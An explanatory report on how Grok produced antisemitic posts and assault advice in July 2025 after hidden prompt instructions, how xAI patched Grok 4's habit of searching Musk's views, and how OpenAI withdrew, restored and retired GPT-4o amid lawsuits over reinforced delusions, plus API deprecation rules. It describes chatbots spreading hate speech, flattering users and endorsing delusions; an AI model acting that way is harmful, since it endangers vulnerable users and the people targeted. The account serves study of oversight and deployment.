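These lines led Grok to prioritize the thread over its other instructions. In one case, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". When users asked Grok about the post, it commented on the surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. Someone then asked which twentieth-century figure was best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler.

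When a user asks a follow-up question in such a thread, the model reads its own earlier replies along with an instruction to match their tone. xAI said that the old prompt lines made the bot reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. In other threads, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. It also gave users advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, and assaulting him.

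xAI said that it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the public bot at about 3:13 p.m., citing an increase in abusive use. The pause came 16 hours and 13 minutes after the code update and was the first mitigation that clearly worked. xAI then deleted the appended instructions and tested the system on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. X deleted some of the posts several hours after they appeared, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

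xAI also edited the public prompt several times that month, so it helps to see the changes in order.

| Date in July, Pacific time | Change to the public bot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI publishes a rewritten prompt with the "politically incorrect" line | GitHub logs |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | Upstream code adds the old instructions | xAI's statement |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables replies | xAI's statement |
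| 8 July, night | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | GitHub logs |
| 11 July | xAI adds instructions to act more independently and not blindly trust mainstream media | New York Times analysis |
| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that permits "politically incorrect" answers | New York Times analysis |

### Which instructions caused the antisemitic posts

Before xAI published its explanation, people suspected the line about politically incorrect claims in Grok's public prompt, because it was only two days old and seemed to fit what Grok was posting. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. xAI may have suspected the line too, since the company removed it that night.

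The timing supports xAI's later account. GitHub's logs date the public line to 6 July, and the worst posts appeared on 8 July, within a day of the code update. The gap between the prompt change and the posts may have been shorter than the logs suggest, because Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that xAI had changed the prompt on 7 July. The logs record when xAI uploaded a file, which may not be when it put the prompt into service.

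The fault also seems to have been limited to the public bot. According to Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No*, all reports suggested that the private Grok was unaffected. xAI said that all other services using its models were unaffected too. If xAI had caused the fault by retraining a model that both versions shared, the private Grok would probably have shown it too. But the public bot could have been using different weights.

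Some of the bad answers seem to have started before the code update. Mowshowitz gives examples that he dates to before the "MechaHitler" posts. In one, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be harmful. In another, it agreed that a particular group put subversive themes into Hollywood films, and it named Jewish executives. If he has the order right and these replies came before Monday night, the old instructions cannot have caused them. The rewritten prompt or a change in training would be a better explanation.

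Mowshowitz did not believe the public line could have caused the whole episode, and was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have had no such effect. He quoted another observer, Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a larger edit two days earlier that removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Walls also thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI was fine-tuning the model, and Mowshowitz started from that assumption. One way fine-tuning could have gone wrong is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give harmful answers in one area starts giving them in others.

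Mowshowitz wrote on 9 July, three days before xAI disclosed the old instructions. His argument that the public line was too weak to explain Grok's behaviour fits xAI's account, in which other lines caused the problem. He argued for fine-tuning partly because he had no better explanation. On 17 July, after the disclosure, The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts agreed Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok, changing its prompt or doing both to make it more right-wing.

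On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and he later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work, so his second explanation is close to xAI's account. Compliance cannot explain every reply. Some contained Nazi references that no user had asked for, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted. An instruction to match the tone of a hostile thread might explain those.

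The old instructions probably triggered the worst posts, and the new public prompt may have made such posts easier to trigger. xAI could provide better evidence, but it has published only the conclusions of its ablation tests. It did not say how often the bot produced hateful replies with and without each line of the prompt, or whether the "politically incorrect" line was present during those tests.

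### What a published prompt leaves out

Readers of xAI's GitHub repository on 8 July would not have seen the lines that xAI later blamed. Willison pointed out that the deprecated code's sentence about offending people was not in the history of the published prompts. The code also repeated, almost word for word, at least one passage that xAI had published, the "extremely skeptical" passage that Saeedy quoted from the 16 May prompt.

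According to Willison, xAI updates the repository by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service. This would prevent xAI from forgetting to publish an edit, but it might not have revealed the July instructions. GitHub's listing for xAI shows that the prompts are written in Jinja, a language for templates that software fills in. Other code can add text to the finished prompt without changing the template. To show what the model received, xAI would have to publish the assembled prompt, with users' posts removed. It could also compare each assembled prompt with the approved template and raise an alarm if it found unexpected text.

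Asking Grok about its prompt is not a reliable alternative. In May, Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it claimed was the text of the altered prompt, but it told CNBC that it had not been programmed to promote "white genocide". Platformer warned against trusting Grok's account because chatbots make things up. In July, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of xAI's next model, could not get it to reveal its prompt. Willison first thought this was deliberate secrecy, and later that it might be a display fault.

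In another case, Grok answered a question about Musk in the first person, as if it were him. The blogger Goedecke said he would bet that the prompt contained, or had contained, something like an instruction to respond as Musk would. The public files could not settle this, because an instruction missing from them might have been added somewhere else.

Publishing the prompts still gave outsiders evidence they would otherwise have lacked. Journalists could compare successive prompts and date the addition and removal of the "politically incorrect" line.

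### How the May safeguards performed in July

xAI had promised in May that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. In July an update to other software changed the prompt's contents, so a rule that covered only the prompt file would not have caught it. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the code. It did describe its usual testing, which includes trying the bot's prompt and tools against the range of personas found on X. Either xAI did not run those tests on this update or they failed to detect the problem. After the incident, the company said that it had added further checks before release.

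Review is also less useful when the people in charge want the change. Musk had said publicly that he was changing Grok's politics, and the "politically incorrect" line fit that aim. A reviewer could have asked what else the line might do, but would have had no reason to treat it as unauthorised.

The promised monitoring team should have been most useful overnight. The code update went live at 11 p.m., and xAI says it noticed the bad replies the next morning. Even if it noticed them just before noon, it took more than three hours to disable the bot, and Saeedy reported that the posts became increasingly inflammatory during this time. xAI has not said when the first hateful reply appeared or whether anyone was watching overnight, so it is unclear how much of the overnight delay was a failure of monitoring. The delay after discovery is easier to judge, because xAI could have paused the bot before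 it knew the cause.

Prompt changes are attractive because they are quick, but mistakes in them also reach users quickly. According to Platformer, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the obvious place to make a very fast change without regard for its effect on the rest of the system. Platformer contrasted this with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's chatbot altered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To make it, Anthropic had to find the parts of the model associated with the bridge and amplify them, which took far more work than writing a sentence.

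Other companies also edit system prompts to make ordinary repairs. Drew Breunig reviewed Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many "hotfixes", short passages added to correct problems discovered after release. One told Claude to recognise Trump as president, because its training data ended in October 2024, before he took office.

Musk also used quick prompt changes to alter Grok's opinions. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WBUR (2025). The first answer is hard to call a fault, since the question asks for an opinion. But replacing an answer overnight leaves little time to find out what else the new instruction has changed.

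### Musk on the limits of the system prompt

On 12 July, the day of xAI's apology, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly difficult to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is a model before post-training. Musk promised in the same post that the next one, V7, would be much better (reproduced in Maginative, 2025).

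Musk's explanation seems to conflict with xAI's statement of the same day, which said that the cause was independent of the underlying model, but the two may have been addressing different problems. xAI was explaining what changed on the night of 7 July, while Musk was explaining why he could not find instructions that gave Grok the political outlook he wanted without also producing extremism.

Musk's view that prompts have limited power over a model's outlook has some support. Mowshowitz quoted Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who thought a prompt could make a model sound right-wing but would leave it full of contradictions. Roon thought instructions could not easily change a model's writing style, worldview or taboos. He recommended careful fine-tuning, perhaps on thousands of good answers to sensitive questions.

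The New York Times tested the effect of the prompts more directly by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters sent the questions through the API with xAI's system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and some results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

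By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompts had a large effect, but they did not always move answers in the direction Musk wanted.

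The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This makes it less likely that "garbage" in the foundation model alone gave Grok a strong slant. However, questions about ordinary politics do not test how readily the model would produce antisemitism in a hostile thread, and Musk might consider the neutral answers too left-wing.

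### Patching Grok 4

xAI introduced Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, and users soon found two new faults. When someone asked for its surname, the model had none to give, so it searched the internet. There it found a viral meme that used the name "MechaHitler". xAI had removed the instructions behind the July posts, but the publicity about those posts was still online for the new model to find.

The other fault was that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. When Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). AFP described the same behaviour in response to a question about New York's mayoral election, but in the agency's own tests Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions. Users who asked "Who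 should one support" instead of "Who do you support" got longer answers based on a range of sources.

Grok 4's published prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said. So xAI was now using the prompt to correct behaviour that did not come from an instruction in it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o.

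By 13 July, according to the public GitHub history, xAI's prompt instructed Grok not to automatically base its views on its developers' public statements. A comment in the file stated that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI evidently regarded the new wording as temporary. On 15 July, xAI strengthened the instruction, directing Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025).

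xAI addressed the surname in a separate edit, instructing Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", which suggests that some users could still get Grok to search by asking.

Other changes addressed the kind of manipulation that users had tried on the public bot. If someone asked a subjective political question and demanded a particular format or a partisan answer, Grok could ignore that demand. Under the revised prompt, it was also not to engage directly when it detected manipulation or provocation, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

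The permission to make politically incorrect claims remained after these edits, though one version required empirical evidence rather than anecdotes. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that the mid-July prompt for Grok 4 still contained the permission. xAI had removed the line from the public bot on 8 July, but it keeps separate prompts for the bot and the chat assistant. The Times found that the bot had the permission again on 15 July. By then Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3, so the line's return did not recreate the conditions of 8 July.

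xAI announced the Grok 4 patches as mitigations and said that it would keep monitoring the model. It did not publish figures for how often Grok 4 had searched for Musk's views before the edits and how often it did so afterwards. Because the behaviour depended on the subject and even on the pronoun in the question, a few normal answers after 15 July would not be enough to show that the patch had worked.

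## GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired, August 2025 to 2026

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model after the sycophancy rollback, until OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. So many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, families were suing the company over deaths and breakdowns they blamed on the model.

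### Five days in August

Each ChatGPT account lost GPT-4o and seven other models when it received GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Existing conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. One customer claimed in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, that support staff had promised in writing on 22 June that no existing model would be removed.

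OpenAI presented the change as a simplification. One system would pick a model for users, who had been choosing from a menu with names such as o3 and o4-mini. But many users liked GPT-4o's manner. A Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. Around noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman replied on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan.

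OpenAI restored GPT-4o in two steps. Plus users got it back over the weekend through an option to show legacy models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. On 12 August OpenAI returned it to the standard menu for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users, who had also had GPT-4o as their default, did not get it back.

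| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Who could still use GPT-4o there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 rollout begins | Accounts that had not yet received GPT-5 |
| 9–10 August 2025 | Legacy option appears | Plus users who switched it on |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns to the standard menu | All paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces retirement | All paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves the menu | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, inside custom versions of ChatGPT |
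| 3 April 2026 | Final retirement | Nobody |

OpenAI did not describe the August withdrawal as a safety measure, but a few days earlier it had admitted in a post that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* treats the withdrawal as a response to public reports of psychotic episodes among users. OpenAI restored GPT-4o that month because customers wanted it, despite the faults it had just acknowledged, whereas in April it had restored an older model to remove a fault.

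### Fifteen days' notice

OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement on 29 January, and its release notes confirm that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February. Those 15 days were short of the promised "plenty of notice". In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. The original GPT-5 models, Instant and Thinking, had been meant to replace GPT-4o but also left ChatGPT on 13 February.

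OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say which users it was counting. Digital Trends reported more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.1 percent of that would be about 900,000 people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so its share among people with access must have been higher than 0.1 percent.

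Safety may have been another reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models, according to The Decoder. The two reasons are compatible, but OpenAI cited only the model's unpopularity in its public notice, so users who read nothing else would not have learned that the company had doubts about the model's safety.

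According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old GPT-4o conversations continue by default in GPT-5.3 Instant or a version of GPT-5.4. A new model can therefore continue from months of GPT-4o's answers, including any that encouraged a delusion. OpenAI retired GPT-4o only in ChatGPT and kept it available through the API.

### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o returned to the standard menu. They allege that the model coached their 16-year-old son, Adam, towards suicide, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. Seven more suits followed in November. Four concern suicides, and three claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, some of which led to inpatient psychiatric care. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI rushed its safety testing to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google's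 Gemini, according to Sakshi Post's *Families sue OpenAI over alleged suicides, psychological harm linked to ChatGPT*.

In early February 2026, a California judge ruled that 13 suits against OpenAI should be consolidated. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal was still reporting "at least 13" suits over GPT-4o in October. The total is probably higher, since at least one more plaintiff sued over GPT-4o in April. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five other complaints around the same time. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, so these cases should not be added to the GPT-4o count.

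These are allegations, and OpenAI denies them. The Journal also counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 that followed extended ChatGPT conversations, some of them with models other than GPT-4o. Nobody has established that the conversations caused these events, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Psychologists and psychiatrists who study such cases write that it is not yet possible to distinguish the cases a chatbot caused from those it made worse or those that merely coincided with its use.

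The dates in two of the suits bear on whether the April 2025 update was to blame. John Jacquez had controlled his schizoaffective disorder for five years. According to Soha's *Người đàn ông kiện OpenAI vì ảo giác từ ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese account of his suit, GPT-4o began endorsing his theory of "mathematical cosmology" in September 2024, seven months before the sycophantic update. In April 2025, after OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory, the chatbot allegedly took the name Amari, called him a prophet and said it loved him. He spent four weeks in hospital. The account links the chatbot's behaviour in April to the memory feature and doesn't give exact dates, so it is unclear whether any of it happened while the faulty update was in service.

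The suit filed in April 2026 concerns events after the rollback. An anonymous woman says her former partner used GPT-4o to produce false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. When she urged him in July 2025 to stop using ChatGPT and get help, ChatGPT allegedly told him he had the highest level of mental health. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, OpenAI flagged his account as a threat, but an employee reviewed and restored it the next day. He was arrested in January 2026. If he was still using GPT-4o in ChatGPT in autumn 2025, he could do so only because OpenAI had brought the model back.

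If the allegations in these two suits are accurate, GPT-4o reinforced delusions both before the April update and after the rollback. Jacquez also says that GPT-5's cooler answers in August, together with reports about other users, helped him recognise what had happened to him, which suggests that replacing the model worked as a correction for at least one plaintiff.

### GPT-4o compared with its successors

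In the most detailed comparison, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), psychologists, psychiatrists and computer scientists at the City University of New York and King's College London studied how models respond late in a long delusional conversation, because most earlier tests had lasted only 8 to 20 turns. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. The team then gave the 116-turn conversation to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side.

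They then sent each model test messages in which Lee proposed, for example, to stop his psychiatric medication, cut off his family or hide his beliefs from his doctor. They sent twelve of these messages to every model three times: with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns and after all 116. Four more made sense only after the full conversation. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages the ratings for four behaviours: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score averages the ratings for four others, including challenging the belief and referring him to outside help.

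| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o became less safe as the conversation grew. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. GPT-5.2 Instant, by contrast, intervened more as the history grew. This is encouraging for people whose old chats moved to newer models, because the experiment also had a model continue a conversation that another model had let go wrong. However, OpenAI moved those chats to later versions than GPT-5.2, and the study did not cover those versions.

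Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024, so their results don't cover the April 2025 update or the version OpenAI restored. They found this early model only mildly flattering. Across the study, praise for the user did not reliably accompany risky answers, which fits the weakly related scores on *Syco-bench*. GPT-4o's main weakness in these tests was credulity. When Lee described a malevolent being in his mirror, the model suggested that he contact a paranormal investigator, even with no earlier conversation.

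The study used one invented patient and recorded one answer to each message in nearly every case. A single rater scored 135 of the 195 answers. The researchers used the API without a system prompt, while ChatGPT adds its own. These limits matter less for the large gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 than for small differences such as the one between GPT-4o and Gemini.

The saved conversation is also evidence about the August replacement. Lee was talking to the first GPT-5 Instant, in the ordinary ChatGPT app in September 2025. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming a form of consciousness and helping him keep a log of evidence for the simulation. A researcher had steered it there, so the conversation shows only that the model could behave this way. Graders for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* saw similar lapses. One wrote that GPT-5 in the chat interface had redirected the user and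 reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. In that study, GPT-5 and GPT-4o suggested outside help about equally often, but only GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to recognise distress better, and GPT-5.2 followed in December.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested 77 model variants in over 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Its results, published in August 2026, covered 14 behaviours. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic by supplying anonymised patterns from a week of real chats, but not the chats themselves.

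Earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82 percent of simulated chats, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. The 82 percent figure is the worst result in a group of models and may not be GPT-4o's. Transluce found that newer models did much better in obvious crises, and rated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage dependence. But most models would still help write a farewell note or a story about the user's own suicide, even when the user was clearly in distress.

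### What attached users lost

Replacing a model can also distress people who were attached to it. This happened in February 2023, when the maker of Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role play after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Users described heartbreak, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. They attributed the reaction to a sense that the original companion no longer existed. On 24 March 2023, Replika let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version. OpenAI restored GPT-4o much sooner, but also only for some users.

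A larger study published in 2026 analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major model changes at Replika and ChatGPT. Landes reports in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in Replika communities and from 20 to 33 percent in ChatGPT communities. The researchers also ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants. According to the summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), people more often described the change as a loss and wanted the old version back after the updates.

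The study is good evidence that users disliked these changes, but weaker evidence of how many were grieving. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and a negative post may express frustration with slower or less useful answers rather than grief. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27 percent of the posts examined from #Keep4o, the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some users had lost a working tool or resented having no choice.

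Making a model safer may also make it feel colder. *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* describes the "lost empathy" of the newer models as a shift from missing crises to sometimes saying too much. A user who wanted sympathy after a bad day could get an unwanted helpline referral. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2026 that its newer models could be preachy or overly cautious.

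Restoring the old model may not be the kindest response to users' sense of loss. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab studied posts from five communities of people with AI companions. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, some users became stuck trying to recover the old personality when the loss seemed reversible. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, it showed users that protest could bring the model back, and it set no retirement date. This may have made the retirement in February harder for them, although nobody has measured the effect.

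### Whether it should have gone sooner

Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He cried when he learned of its retirement and said that "getting rid of it is evil". But lawyers for the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, and Jacquez wants his suit to force GPT-4o off the market altogether. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o.

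Neither Estrella's account nor the 300 cases settles the question. Another model might also have helped Estrella. GPT-4o was the default in the most widely used chatbot for over a year, so it would appear in most reported cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. The controlled comparisons are better evidence, and they support the critics when GPT-4o is compared with its successors of late 2025. By December, OpenAI had a model that did far better than the original GPT-4o with the same delusional user, but it kept GPT-4o in its model menu for two more months.

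Forcing everyone onto GPT-5 on 7 August is harder to justify, because the first GPT-5 was only a partial improvement and users had no time to prepare. Other research cited in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* found that anxiety and suicide-related expression rose immediately after disruptions to AI companions, and that several reactions were worse where users had little support during the change. An abrupt withdrawal can therefore put some of the same vulnerable people at risk. OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o on 12 August with a fixed end date and used the time before then to help people switch to GPT-5.

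Altman said instead that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support the model. Usage is a poor guide for this fault. Nicholls and colleagues cite real chat logs in which exchanges of affection, or claims that the chatbot was sentient, were followed by much longer conversations. Some of the people most at risk may have helped keep GPT-4o's usage up.

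## Pinned API versions and deprecation schedules

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, API customers could keep using it. The model name in a customer's code and the provider's retirement rules determine how long the customer keeps a model and how quickly a correction reaches them.

### Snapshots and aliases

Every API request names a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, a dated version that stays fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 or Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a new version at any time. Staying on one snapshot is called version pinning.

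According to Google's release notes, the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to gemini-3-flash-preview on 21 January 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May. Customers who used the alias changed models twice without editing their code, and for nearly four months they were using a preview. A model's name doesn't always show whether a customer has pinned a version. In a May 2026 list from Google Cloud, gemini-2.5-pro was both an alias and the name of the stable version it pointed to.

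OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and updated it in June, August, October and November, according to the company's *Changelog*. On 8 May, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw two older aliases, gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, according to its *Deprecations* page. Each of those was tied to one generation of models, whereas chat-latest can move a customer from one generation to the next. OpenAI recommends its other models for production use.

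Pinning protects customers from a bad update because their requests never reach the new version. It also lets them roll back an update themselves. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, used for voice applications, to a December snapshot. It told customers who needed the previous version to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. Customers could therefore reverse the update by changing the model name in their requests, without having to convince OpenAI that something was wrong.

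But pinning also prevents customers from getting fixes automatically. If a provider finds a fault in a snapshot and corrects its own app with a prompt patch, a router rule or a different version, pinned customers' requests still go to the faulty weights. Each customer has to learn of the fault, test a replacement and update its product. Its users usually don't know which snapshot the product uses, so they may not realise that a fault they read about affects them.

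Customers can patch their own developer prompts in the meantime, though OpenAI is withdrawing one tool for doing so. Since June 2025, customers have been able to store versioned prompts on OpenAI's platform and refer to them from their software. OpenAI has scheduled the feature's removal for 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move the prompts into their application code. Many of them will then need a new software release to patch a prompt.

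### GPT-4o in the API

The sycophantic update of April 2025 may have been available through the API, but only under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024. The three dated snapshots of the standard GPT-4o model came out in May, August and November 2024, so customers who had pinned one of them could not have received the April update. Because the April version has no dated snapshot, researchers cannot request it through the API to measure how sycophantic it was.

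OpenAI withdrew the alias and the snapshots at different times:

| Version of GPT-4o | Last day or shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model in ChatGPT's menu, for most paying users | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Several audio and search previews | 23 July 2026 | About three months |
| August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

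OpenAI's notice of the February shutdown covered only chatgpt-4o-latest, although VentureBeat reported it under a headline about the end of API access to GPT-4o. The dates for the previews come from *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an OpenAI email posted on the company's forum. OpenAI currently lists the last two snapshots among its upcoming shutdowns. Customers who pinned those snapshots will have had GPT-4o for 335 days longer than most ChatGPT subscribers.

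The risk from those extra months is hard to judge, because Nicholls and colleagues did not test these two snapshots and because the risk depends on how a company uses the model. A company that uses GPT-4o to sort invoices is unlikely to expose anyone to the model's tendency to accept delusions as true, but a company that built a companion app on it might.

Microsoft's June 2026 schedule for Azure lists 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for all three versions of GPT-4o. If Microsoft kept to that date, Azure customers lost the November 2024 snapshot 105 days before OpenAI's direct customers will lose it.

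GPT-5.5 is a second example of a model with different retirement dates in the app and the API. It was due to leave ChatGPT in October 2026, about six months after its release. OpenAI's list of API shutdowns includes notices issued as late as 10 November, but the only version of GPT-5.5 on it is a preview for cybersecurity work. If OpenAI gives its usual six months' notice, the main model will stay in the API until at least May 2027. Microsoft's June schedule lists its retirement from Azure as 23 April 2027. If someone discovers a serious fault in GPT-5.5 this winter, the model may already be gone from ChatGPT while other companies' products still depend on it.

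### How much notice providers give

Deprecation is notice that a provider will withdraw a version, and retirement is the day the version stops working. Providers don't always use the words this way. In Azure's API responses, for example, the status "Deprecated" means that a model has already been retired.

The main rules are in the providers' own documentation, including Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*:

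| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens to requests at retirement | Stated exception for faster withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | They fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail | None in this policy |
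| Google, Gemini API | Advance notice, but no minimum period | They fail, or Google sends them to a newer model | None in this policy |
| Microsoft, Azure | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | They fail or go to a replacement, depending on the deployment and its settings | Compliance or security issues |

OpenAI's six-month minimum notice period should apply to the GPT-4o snapshots, but on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027, three months later. It gave the same notice that day for GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both models. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the original GPT-5 and for GPT-5.1, but doesn't explain the difference in its list.

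Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period, but its notices have become shorter. It gave customers 181 days to stop using Claude 2 in 2025 and 189 days to stop using Claude Opus 3. For the four retirements it announced between February and September 2026, it gave 60 to 62 days. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make those models available again.

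Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own API and to Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure that sells models from several companies. But Microsoft's June schedule listed Claude Opus 4.1 until 19 October, 75 days after Anthropic's retirement date of 5 August. Microsoft may have corrected the entry later, but a customer who checked only that schedule would have planned for the wrong date. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which is how Claude 3 Haiku stayed available after Anthropic retired it.

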